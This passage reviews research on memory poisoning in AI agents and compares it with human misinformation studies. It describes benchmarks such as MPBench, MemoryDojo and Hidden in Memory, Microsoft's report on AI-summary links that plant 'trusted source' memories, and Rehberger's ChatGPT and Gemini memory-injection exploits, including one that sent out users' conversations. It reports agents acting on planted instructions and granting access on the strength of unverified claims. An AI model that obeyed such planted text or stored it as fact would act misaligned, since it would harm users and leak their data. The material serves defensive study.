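The classic demonstration that people can keep using information after it has been corrected is a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. People read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet near the start of the fire contained oil paint and gas cylinders. A later one said that the closet had been empty. When people answered questions about the fire, such as why there was so much smoke, many still referred to the paint or the gas. Most could also report the correction when asked.

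Johnson and Seifert found that an immediate retraction worked no better than a late one. This was evidence against one possible reason for the false message's continued influence, that people had already drawn conclusions from it and failed to go back and revise them. A replacement explanation did help. When the messages also gave evidence of arson, people referred to the paint and gas much less often.

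The usual explanation for this is that a bare retraction leaves the smoke and explosions without a cause, and people tend to prefer a doubtful cause to none. Arson gives them another cause, so they no longer need the paint. Another explanation is that a question about smoke brings the paint to mind more easily than the later retraction. A replacement would help here too, by giving people something else to recall. Both explanations could be true, and the benefit of a replacement isn't evidence for one over the other.

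In either case, a replacement works because it explains the same facts, whether or not it is true. A convincing but false story about arson would presumably displace the paint explanation just as well. The method therefore improves discrimination only if the replacement is correct.

A good debriefing may work partly in this way. Greene and colleagues told people that they had never got lost in the mall and explained where the story had come from. Some of the few who still believed they had been lost said that the event made sense or was the sort of thing that would have happened.

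People can also remember a claim without using it. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (Xie, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 275 mock jurors encountered false information during a simulated deliberation. Misinformation that favoured the prosecution had a clearer effect on what they thought they had heard at the trial than on their judgements of the case. A correction may therefore improve people's memory for sources without changing their conclusions, or do the reverse.

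### The tainted truth effect

General distrust can lead people to reject true details, even when the warning behind it is justified. In 2007, Echterhoff and two co-workers found that warned people rejected some details they had seen for themselves because the discredited account had also mentioned them. They named this the **tainted truth effect**. If this happened to Anna, she would leave the ladder out of her statement because the neighbour had also talked about it.

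The effect can arise when people reject any detail that feels familiar but that they can't clearly trace to the event. This removes false details, but also true ones whose source they remember only weakly.

Most post-warning studies could easily miss the tainted truth effect. Blank and Launay found almost no loss in memory for control details, but an account often omits these details or describes them only in general terms, so a warning about the account is unlikely to affect memory for them. To detect the effect, researchers need to test details that the account repeated correctly.

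Smołka and Rubínová found no significant loss of accurate memory in their planned analysis, but an additional analysis using a different statistical model did show one on the multiple-choice test. Bücken and colleagues describe two experiments by Szpitalak and co-workers in which a direct warning lowered the accuracy of people who had not been misled, but a short film about memory errors did not. Spearing's video did not harm true memories either. Teaching people how memory goes wrong therefore seems less risky than telling them to distrust a source, though its benefits have also been smaller or less consistent.

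How much a warning helps depends on how much of the account is false. In Karanian's experiment, the pre-warning raised accuracy by 22 points on falsely described details and lowered it by 4 points on correctly described ones. If that small loss was real, the warning would increase overall accuracy only when more than about 15% of the specific details in an account were false. Karanian's summary contained as many false details as true ones, so the warning helped a great deal. If Anna's neighbour was wrong about only one detail in ten, the same warning would make Anna slightly less accurate overall, although she would be more likely to get the colour of the van right.

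## Experiments and incidents in which agent memory was poisoned

The first experiments on memory poisoning gave the attacker extensive access. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory. Lin and colleagues report that poisoning fewer than 0.1% of the records made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time. In MINJA (2025), the attacker could only send the agent requests, but still got it to save harmful records.

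Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, argue that both attacks are impractical because an outsider would need the user's login details to reach the agent or its memory. The main studies from 2026 assume a weaker attacker, who can only leave text where an agent will read it, such as a web page, shared document or email.

### Three stages and three success rates

To affect a later session, the attacker's text has to get through three stages: writing, retrieval and use. Suppose the writer stores the claim in 60% of attempts, the retriever returns 50% of the stored claims, and the reader acts on 70% of the claims it receives. The overall success rate is

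0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

The agent acts on 21% of the false claims that an attacker tries to plant, 35% of those that are stored and 70% of those that the retriever returns. A study could truthfully report any of these figures as the attack's success rate.

The overall rate doesn't show where the other attempts failed. An agent that stores only 30% of false claims but retrieves all of them also ends up at 21%. But the first agent has twice as many false records in its store, and any of them may come up again. If each related request independently gives a stored claim a 35% chance of taking effect, 53% of attempts will have worked at least once after five requests. Real requests are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate, but an attack that seldom works on a single request can still affect a large share of users over time.

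Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the overall rate only if researchers measure each stage on the claims that survived the one before. The retriever searches the memory writer's version of the attacker's text. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier attacks on four memory systems. Retrieval succeeded 93.1% of the time when the store held the original text, but 77.9% after a memory writer had processed it.

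### Six ways to get a false record stored

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases, to measure separately whether planted instructions enter an agent's memory and whether they affect the agent later. In each case, the agent carries out an ordinary task, such as reading a file or an email that contains a planted instruction. The researchers then search the memory store for the instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, they make a related request and check whether the agent's answer or actions reflect the instruction.

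The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same language model (GPT-OSS-120B) and default settings. The six classes of attack cover all four occasions on which an agent writes to memory. In the table, "later effect" is the percentage of stored instructions that influenced the new session.

| What the agent encounters | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later effect |
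|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An order that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until it seems important enough for a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| An invented fact that looks useful | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| An invented record of a successful task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
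| A task that leads the agent to write a harmful procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Averaging these results, Dash and colleagues found that the agent stored harmful content 50.46% of the time and that, once stored, the content affected a later session 41.05% of the time. They call the second figure a retrieval success rate, but they judged it by what the agent did, so it covers both retrieval and use.

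Each of these figures averages the rates for two very different agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, so it describes neither well. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Since both agents ran on the same model, the gap must come from how they are built. Hermes saves information more freely than OpenClaw. It also puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false record enters the model's context without a search. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls the search tool.

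The invented facts most closely resemble the misinformation in the human experiments, because they contain no instruction to remember anything. OpenClaw stored few of them, but Hermes stored nearly two-thirds.

Other models might give different results. In the email, Slack and web-browsing tests, the researchers put the planted text in a block labelled as external data and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. This resembles the warnings given beforehand in the human trials and may have made the agents more careful than in ordinary use.

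### False memories about the user

Some attacks aim to make an assistant store false memories about its user. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted text designed to do this in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, then had a user ask an assistant about each one. They tested six models on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs, the false memory was relevant to conversation, for example that the user preferred a certain brand or held a certain political belief. In the other 200, it was relevant to actions, for example that the user always wanted exported files uploaded to a particular address.

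When the assistant's own model decided what to store, it saved between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the conversational memories. For actions, the range was 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97.0% (GPT-5.4).

In a second design, a separate model wrote the memories. It saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so a false claim in the document could reach memory only if the answer included it. All six assistants ended up with fewer false memories under this design. Given the same conversations, the five models tested as memory writers stored between 24% and 64% of the false memories.

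Pulipaka and colleagues put 400 of the false memories into the store, whether or not each model had saved them, so that they could test the later stages on the same number of memories for every model. They then started new conversations, half of them on subjects related to the false memory. A language model chose which memories were relevant to each request. It returned the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

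A plain similarity search was less selective because it always returned a fixed number of records. Even when it returned only five of 40 to 60 records, it included the false memory for at least 98% of the unrelated requests in the action tests. Requests to an agent apparently resemble false memories about its work too closely for similarity to be a good filter.

Once a false memory about an action had reached a model, the model acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests when the request was related to the memory, and in 6% to 17% when the request was unrelated. The higher range, the study's most prominent result, measures use after retrieval, although the paper's introduction calls it a retrieval rate.

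Pulipaka and colleagues also followed individual attempts through all three stages for five of the models. With related requests about actions, Kimi K2.6 stored 83 of 100 false memories, the retriever returned 81 of those, and the model acted on 66. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only three, but the retriever returned all three and the model acted on every one, for an overall rate of 3%. For conversational memories, the overall rates ranged from 41% to 74%.

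The results also show why multiplying average rates from separate tests can mislead. False memories that would lead an agent to send private data to an outsider were among the hardest to get stored. But once they were in the context window, every model acted on them more often than on false memories calling for any other kind of action.

In the experiment, the models often treated an invented health condition or religious practice as a real constraint and changed their advice to fit. The experiment is closer to implanting a false childhood event than to the misinformation effect, because it did not pair each false memory with a true one that it contradicted.

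Torres and colleagues found a similar pattern in assistants that read email. In their example, an email falsely claims that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant later sends messages meant for that colleague to the attacker. Across five agents, planted content reached memory about 98% of the time on average and later changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. An attack's success therefore depended mainly on whether the agent retrieved and used the planted content.

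### What happens over many sessions

Measuring how long a false record remains active requires more than one later request. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) reported tests on 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging, with each task in its own session. In one session, a tool returned a result containing an attacker's instruction, and the attacker did nothing more. Later sessions began with a fresh context window, so the instruction could reach them only through memory.

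The researchers ran these sequences with five memory systems and the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The table covers the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. A run is one pass through a sequence. The instruction counted as stored or retrieved even if only a fragment of it was.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Runs that carried it out at least once |
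|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

The planted instruction affected almost the same share of later tasks with Mem0 as with Graphiti, but for different reasons. Mem0 often failed to store the instruction, probably because its writer extracts only facts from a session. Graphiti stored it nearly every time but seldom retrieved it, because its search returns facts about how things are related instead of the original text. In one banking run, the store held the instruction word for word, but the search returned facts that didn't include it.

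Agents often did not act on the instruction even when they retrieved it. With four of the systems, the agent carried out the instruction in about a quarter of the tasks where it was retrieved, and with Mem0 in 14%. These rates are much lower than the 60% to 89% in *Hidden in Memory*, but the studies used different models, instructions and tasks, and MemoryDojo counted every later task, even those that had little to do with the instruction.

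The last two columns of the table measure different risks. Letta carried out the instruction in twice as many later tasks as Graphiti but in fewer runs, because its failures were concentrated in a small number of runs that failed repeatedly. A company with thousands of users might care most about how many of them are affected, while a single user might care most about how often the agent misbehaves.

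Yang and colleagues also found evidence that agents can reinforce a false record by using it, much as people strengthen a mistake by retelling it. An agent that carries out the instruction may save an account of what it did, creating a second record with the same content. Depending on the system, agents retrieved a later copy in 18% to 40% of the tasks in which they retrieved the instruction, usually along with the original. The researchers suggest that several copies may make an instruction look like an established requirement, but their results do not separate the effect of the copies from that of the original.

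In another set of tests, the researchers added about 50 ordinary conversations to the memory before running sequences that mixed all four kinds of work. All five systems retrieved the instruction less often, and carried it out in fewer later tasks, than they did on mixed sequences without those conversations. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% of later tasks to 8%, and it never carried out the instruction.

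Most systems still stored the instruction about as often as before, so the most likely explanation is that it was competing with many more records. Experiments that begin with a nearly empty store may therefore overstate the risk per request for someone who has used an assistant for months. The risk over a long period can still be high. In these tests, Memora carried out the instruction in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs.

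### Attempts on deployed products

The best evidence that people outside laboratories try to poison assistants' memory comes from Microsoft (2026). In February, its security researchers described web buttons that offer to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source or to recommend its products. Over 60 days, they found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. The requests came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminals. Free tools for making the buttons were available online.

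These links attack the writing stage. Unlike the outsiders' text in the experiments, their text arrives as though the user had typed it, so an assistant that distrusts outside documents may still follow it. These companies try to raise an assistant's trust in a source rather than plant a single false fact, and that trust could influence every later answer on the subject.

Microsoft found that at least 31 companies had made such attempts, and the true number is probably higher because it searched only links in emails. The figure of 50 refers to different requests, not to people who clicked or assistants that stored anything. Microsoft used a fictional website to show how an assistant could save such a record, and said that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The harms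 it described, such as a firm signing a costly contract after a biased recommendation, were hypothetical.

In *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger writes that text in a linked document or an uploaded image could make ChatGPT store dozens of false memories or delete all the existing ones. Text on a web page worked less reliably. Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

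Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more harmful attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac computers. The planted memory told the app to send the attacker everything the user typed and every answer, so one successful write exposed all later conversations. In September 2024, OpenAI blocked this route for sending data out. Websites and documents could still write false memories, because the fix didn't change how memories were saved.

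Google's Gemini had a similar weakness. It normally avoided saving memories while it processed an outside document. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the planted text delayed the save until the user answered a harmless question, as in the second class of attack in MPBench. Gemini then recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat, and it repeated the false age when asked. Google judged the problem's likelihood and impact to be low.

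These demonstrations prove that particular versions of the products could store false memories, and the Mac attack shows that the consequences could be serious. But Rehberger used test accounts, so the demonstrations do not show how often such attacks happen or that anyone was harmed.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. In the full laboratory tests, Claude had stored only 6.5% of the false memories about actions.

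User reports would probably miss many attempts to poison an agent's memory. When the models in *Hidden in Memory* declined to store a false conversational memory, most of them just answered the user's question, so the user would usually not have known that the document contained an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly rejected the planted text in 42% of these cases, but GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%.

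## Tests from memory psychology run on models and agents

The poisoning experiments mostly measured how often agents accepted a planted claim. Few gave the agent a correct record that the claim contradicted, so they reveal little about how an agent chooses between a true record and later misinformation. Two research teams have adapted human memory experiments to study this choice and to test whether a model can tell where information came from.

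### A misinformation test for agents

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) introduces MemProbe, a set of tests with 56 episodes, each a series of about 22 sessions. An early session gives the agent a fact, such as who owns a project at work. After some unrelated conversation and a few similar facts, another session challenges the original fact. The researchers then question the agent.

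Some challenges are valid updates, and the agent should change its record, for example when the team confirms that the project has a new owner. If a challenge is weak or irrelevant, as when a colleague helps temporarily, the agent should keep its existing record. The competing claim may come from the user, the assistant itself, a software tool, an outdated record or a third party. Each episode ends with four questions drawn from six types: the current fact, the earlier fact, whether it changed, who introduced a claim, whether a competing claim applied, and the order of events.

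MemProbe borrows four designs from memory research and devotes 14 episodes to each:

- **Interference:** similar facts compete with the right one.
- **Misinformation:** later claims come from sources that differ in reliability.
- **Consolidation strength:** the agent has met the original fact once or many times before the challenge.
- **Reconsolidation:** someone reminds the agent of the original fact just before new evidence arrives.

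Ding and Wu summarise the results with two scores. **Plasticity** (P) is the percentage of correct answers in episodes where the agent should accept an update, and **stability** (S) is the percentage in episodes where it should keep the old fact. They combine the two as 2PS / (P + S), which is lower than the average when the scores differ. A system that scored 100 on one and 0 on the other would get 0 instead of 50.

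The test covered six memory systems, each of which received the sessions one at a time. For all six, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered using what the system returned.

| Memory system | Plasticity | Stability | Accuracy on misinformation episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Cognee | 75.0% | 88.4% | 80.4% |
| LangMem | 63.4% | 67.0% | 66.1% |
| Graphiti | 58.9% | 66.1% | 60.7% |
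| MemoryOS | 54.5% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Mem0 | 28.6% | 54.5% | 46.4% |

When the reader received the complete episode instead of stored memories, it scored 91.1% on the 56 questions about misinformation episodes. That is only three more correct answers than with A-MEM, but 25 more than with Mem0.

The plasticity and stability scores both count every question in an episode, including those about sources and earlier facts. An agent could keep the right project owner and still lose points for forgetting who suggested the wrong one. Mem0's plasticity of 28.6% therefore doesn't mean it accepted only 28.6% of valid updates, and its stability of 54.5% doesn't mean misinformation replaced the truth in the remaining cases.

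LangMem and Graphiti had similar overall accuracy, at 65.2% and 62.5%, but differed by type of question. Graphiti gave the earlier fact correctly 96.4% of the time, compared with 67.9% for LangMem. LangMem did better on the current fact, at 80.4% compared with 66.1% for Graphiti.

The misinformation scores also don't measure a misinformation effect in the human sense, because Ding and Wu didn't run the same episodes with a neutral statement in place of the false claim. Without this comparison, a low score may simply mean that a system has a poor memory. Poor memory seems to explain much of Mem0's low score, since it did even worse on the other three kinds of episode. Across the six systems, scores on the four kinds of episode correlated so closely that Ding and Wu treat them as largely a measure of general competence.

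The reconsolidation episodes have a similar limitation. To test whether agents have a counterpart to human reconsolidation, researchers would have to present the same new evidence with and without a reminder and see whether the reminder made the agent more likely to change its record. Ding and Wu report each system's accuracy on these episodes (89.3% for A-MEM and 44.6% for Mem0), but not that comparison. A reminder could also affect an agent simply because it is new text that the memory writer may save.

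Because the first suite is small and a language model helped write its dialogue, Ding and Wu made a second one with 40 episodes, new kinds of facts and dialogue written by a different model. With GPT-5.6 as the reader, A-MEM again came first, at 95.5%, and Mem0 last, at 42.8%. MemoryOS moved from fifth place to third. This time misinformation was Mem0's weakest category, at 34.2%, but that figure comes from only ten episodes. The first and last places therefore seem reliable, but the order between them depends on the test material.

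### Lost in storage or missed by the reader

Ding and Wu's clearest finding was on source fidelity, a score that combines questions about who introduced a claim with questions about the status of a competing claim. The reader scored 66.1% with the complete episodes, but only 17.7% with Mem0. The questions were hard even with all the evidence, but their difficulty can't explain the 48-point gap because the same reader answered them in both cases.

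Ding and Wu examined every wrong answer about a source by hand. If the memories that reached the reader contained no trace of the source, they called the error a storage loss, since no reader could have answered correctly. If the source was there but the reader failed to report it, they called it a reading error. A better model might fix a reading error but not a storage loss.

Thirty-four questions asked for a source. The last column uses this total to show how often the reader failed when the source was available.

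| Memory system | Storage losses | Reading errors | Reading errors as a share of questions where the source was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 2 | 6 | 19% |
| Cognee | 1 | 9 | 27% |
| LangMem | 10 | 9 | 38% |
| Graphiti | 11 | 8 | 35% |
| MemoryOS | 13 | 9 | 43% |
| Mem0 | 20 | 7 | 50% |

The number of reading errors hardly varies, while storage losses range from 1 to 20. Ding and Wu conclude that differences in storage explain the differences in source fidelity. This is mostly right, but there may be a second effect, visible in the last column. With Mem0, the reader had the source for only 14 questions and still missed half of them. Compression may keep a source in the record but make it hard to recognise, although with so few questions this could also be chance.

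Ding and Wu found further evidence by giving the same stored memories to a different reader, Qwen3-32B, which is worse at working out sources. Overall accuracy fell from 88.4% to 72.8% with A-MEM but stayed at 41.5% with Mem0. One would expect the Mem0 result if its memories were already missing so much information that a worse reader made little difference.

The term "storage loss" is slightly too narrow. Ding and Wu looked at the memories that the system returned, so a source that was stored but never retrieved would also count as a storage loss. Their method shows that the failure happened before the reader stage, but not always whether the writer or the retriever caused it.

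Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, separate all three components. They ask the same questions under three conditions and measure accuracy in each:

- *A*₁, with the agent's own store and its own retriever.
- *A*₂, with the agent's own store but a perfect retriever.
- *A*₃, with the relevant parts of the original conversation.

The loss from retrieval is then *A*₂ − *A*₁, the loss from writing is *A*₃ − *A*₂, and the loss from reading is 1 − *A*₃. If accuracy is 50%, 60% and 95% in the three conditions, the losses are 10 points from retrieval, 35 from writing and 5 from reading. Unlike sorting errors by hand, this method shows how much accuracy improves when a researcher repairs one component.

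Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, used a similar method on 48 invented histories, with random codes as answers so that the models could not know them from training. When a model had condensed the history into notes, accuracy was 58 points short of perfect, and writing the notes accounted for 47 of those points. When the store held passages of the original text, accuracy was 45 points short, and retrieval accounted for 36. The tests used only two small models and covered memory for facts, not for their sources, but they show that the weakest component of an agent's memory depends on what the system stores.

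The stage at which an agent's memory fails depends partly on the task. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), whose tasks include choosing between a memory and conflicting evidence, 61% to 62% of errors with three memory systems came after the agent had retrieved the relevant memory. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found a more even spread across stages in 193 failures on LongMemEval. The right fact never reached the store in 76 cases, the system later corrupted or overwrote it in 38, and it was still in the store in the other 79.

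A better model improves only the parts of a memory system that it runs itself. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and the much newer GPT-6 Luna on facts that had changed. With a store of raw passages, the models gave outdated answers 57% and 54% of the time, respectively, because the retriever often failed to supply the current version. When the model also wrote and maintained its own notes, the rate was 50% for GPT-4o mini and 6% for GPT-6 Luna.

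### Can a model recognise its own words?

Reading errors are easier to study when nothing has been lost in storage. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human task in which people see some words and imagine others, then say which were which. The models received pairs of words and had to copy the second word or, if it was blank, think of one. They then had to say whether the second word was external (supplied) or internal (their own), and rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

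The team tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Two of the Gemma versions differ from the others only in a training step that prepares a model to run with less precise numbers, so the sample is less varied than six separate models would be.

In the first experiment, the model judged each word while the pair was still in immediate view. All six models identified their own words correctly every time, but the blank was still visible in the text, which makes the result less impressive. A model that called every word its own would also have scored 100%, and in most conditions the models were biased towards that answer. But in four of the 12 combinations of model and format, they were also perfect or nearly perfect on supplied words, which this bias can't explain.

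Most errors on supplied words began when a model failed to copy the word. In one format, Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word from the one supplied in 63% of trials. If it then labeled that word as its own, the label was in a sense correct. People in laboratories rarely miscopy words, so researchers studying reality monitoring in humans usually don't need to measure copying errors.

The second experiment added what Ranjan and colleagues call a delay. The model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to identify the second word as supplied or its own. In half the conversations, each new message also included feedback on whether the model's previous response was right. The table shows the six models' average accuracy; guessing would give 50%.

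| | Supplied words | Model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| All conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% |

Without feedback, the models wrongly identified most of the words they had generated as words supplied to them. People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake what they imagined for something they perceived. Ranjan and colleagues see the models' better performance on supplied words as support for Johnson and Raye's theory that memories of outside events carry more perceptual detail than memories of imagined ones.

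A simpler explanation is that the models were mostly guessing "supplied". They gave that answer for 76.3% of supplied words, but also for 61.5% of their own. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes the guesses, as in the source-monitoring model described earlier, and leaves only about 15 percentage points. Most models scored near zero on a scale where zero means that a model cannot tell the two kinds of word apart. The exception was Llama 3.3, which scored about 2 on the shorter list.

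On average, feedback changed how the models guessed but not how well they told the words apart. With feedback, they said that 56.5% of the supplied words and 43.3% of their own words had been supplied, a difference of 13 points. But the effect differed between models. Llama 3.3 improved slightly on the shorter list, while Gemma 3 12B fell to nearly −1 on the same scale, which means it tended to give the wrong answer. It must still have had some information about the source, because guessing would have put it at zero.

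Feedback also made copying errors more common. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that correcting a model during a long conversation might increase the mistakes that the corrections are supposed to reduce. However, the feedback added text to every message, so they can't fully separate the effect of correction from that of a longer conversation.

The models' **confidence** did not help in spotting errors. Within a conversation, it averaged only 0.001 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Correct answers had slightly higher confidence without feedback and slightly lower confidence with it. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. Even Llama 3.3, the best at telling the words apart, tended to be more confident when it was wrong if it had received feedback on the shorter list, partly because its confidence differed between the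 two kinds of word. An agent's stated certainty that the user told it something would be poor evidence that the user did.

### How far the comparison goes

The experiment tests how well a model reads a long context, not persistent memory. The pairs stayed in the same conversation, with no memory writer to condense them and no store to search. A delay gives a person's memory time to fade, but for these models it only added text between the word and the question.

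Even that is uncertain, because Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at the software's default. If a conversation grew beyond it, the earliest pairs may have dropped out, leaving the model no basis for an answer. The longer conversations with feedback would have been most at risk.

The six models are also old, released in 2024 or 2025, and Llama 3.3's much better results show that models differed widely even then. The average of 47.6% is therefore not a reliable estimate for current agents.

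Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, came closer to manipulating a cue that people use. They tested six models that process both images and text. While each model processed a plain grey image, they altered its internal activity to introduce a concept such as "dog", then asked what it saw and whether anyone had injected a thought. Only Gemma 3 27B could reliably name the injected concept. It reported seeing the concept in 23% of trials, in 51% when the injection was twice as strong, and in none when it was half as strong.

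This resembles the experiment in which people who imagined a fruit in more detail were more likely to think they had tasted it. But a stronger injection isn't the same as a more detailed mental image, and the model was reporting its present state rather than a memory.

Models can also confuse their own instructions with another model's. In *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026), two copies of a model had different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed and reliability. Xu let one copy read the other's key-value cache, the internal record a model keeps of text it has processed. In about half of its answers, the receiving copy said it had been assigned the other copy's priority, even though the text behind the cache named its owner.

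When the partner instead sent a text message signed with its name, the receiving copy never made this mistake. An unsigned message caused it in 14.6% of answers from one model, Qwen3-4B, and in none from the other, Llama 3.1 8B. Agents usually receive their stored notes as text, so the messages are the closer comparison. In a case this simple, a clear label may be enough for a model to tell two sources apart, if the label is still attached when the note is retrieved.

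## How stored claims gain certainty and authority

Even a clear label can't help if the memory writer removes it. Suppose Ben's assistant reads a stranger's forum post saying that Ben's model of printer "might" need a new part. The memory writer stores a note that Ben's printer needs a new part. The note is more certain than the post and omits that the claim came from a stranger. This is an authority upgrade, a change made during storage that makes a claim look more certain, or more binding, than its source warrants. It can happen without an attacker, and the claim may even be true.

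### A passing remark becomes a record

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested an agent that granted or refused access to a company's resources. The agent recognised four levels of clearance: viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice was only a viewer, but someone mentioned in a conversation that she was now an admin. In one version, the remark came between a complaint about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye. Mem0 stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

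Mem0 and LangMem turned the remark into a flat statement of fact in every trial, while a third system, which stored each message verbatim, never did. The choice of language model to do the writing made little difference, as Mem0 produced a flat statement for at least four of five phrasings with each of four models.

The contrast between 100% and zero is less informative than it looks. In the main comparison, Kwon counted a record as flat if it gave Alice's clearance without a word pointing to its source, such as "said", "noted" or the speaker label "user:". The verbatim store put that label in front of every message, so none of its records could count as flat. The remarks were also casual rather than doubtful, such as a mention that Alice became an admin last Friday, so a flat record of one loses the speaker but adds little certainty.

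A smaller test used real hedges, or words that express doubt, in claims about 12 people. Zep, a product that stores facts as a network of relationships, never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact. But it turned "rumor has it" claims into flat facts for 11 of the 12 people, and it removed the attribution to a speaker for all 12. Zep also kept the original messages, so an agent using it might retrieve both versions.

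The survival of a hedge also depends on how much space the writer has. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, asked models to compress short notes containing a claim with a hedge in brackets. In the first tests, the strongest model kept every hedge, even with only eight words for each note. When eight notes had to fit into 25 words, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the claim and its hedge 21% of the time, stored the claim as a bare fact 28% of the time, and dropped the claim in the remaining cases. The type of material also seems to matter. Kwon cites an earlier collection of stored notes in which 55% of those based on hearsay in conversation lost the signs of how reliable the claim was, compared with 7% of those based on business email.

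### Confident wording and named sources

A flat record can leave out both the doubt about a claim and its source. To test which omission changes an agent's behaviour, Kwon put seven versions of the false claim about Alice directly into the agent's prompt, bypassing the memory store. The table shows how often the agent wrongly granted access.

| How the claim was worded | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
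|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, with a forged "system of record" as the source | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hedged, "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

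The 81% figure depends on the mix of requests in the test. Given a confident claim, the agents granted every request that an admin's clearance would allow and refused only those that required an owner's. They followed confident wording almost regardless of the source it named, but most hedges sharply reduced the number of wrong decisions.

In another test, Alice really was an admin, but the record falsely listed her as a viewer. When that claim was worded confidently, all three models tested refused her every time, so the earlier result was not just a tendency to say yes.

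Kwon concludes that agents respond to confidence and not to source, but the data don't fully support the claim about source. The flat statement had already led agents to grant everything an admin could have, so an official source couldn't raise the rate further. Believing a forged system of record doesn't show that an agent ignores the source, because it may trust official records and have no way to check this one. Better evidence for the claim is that "a user states", a poor reason to give someone access, made a large difference only to Haiku.

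The hedge "reportedly" had almost no effect. When Alice was recorded as "reportedly" an admin, four of the five models granted as many requests as when she was recorded as an admin without the hedge. Sonnet usually noted in its explanation that the claim was unverified, then granted access anyway. GPT-4o mini and Llama didn't mention the doubt.

The five models in the table are old, and they wrongly granted between 27% and 54% of requests across three hearsay wordings, including "reportedly". GPT-5.4, a stronger model, wrongly granted 5%.

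### True facts that go out of date

Kwon also tested a case with no attacker and no false remark. In four long conversations, someone correctly says early on that Alice is an admin, but she later goes back to being a viewer. When the conversation included this change, both Mem0 and LangMem updated their records, and the agent did not wrongly grant any of 16 requests. When the change happened somewhere the agent couldn't see, both products still recorded as fact that Alice was an admin, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

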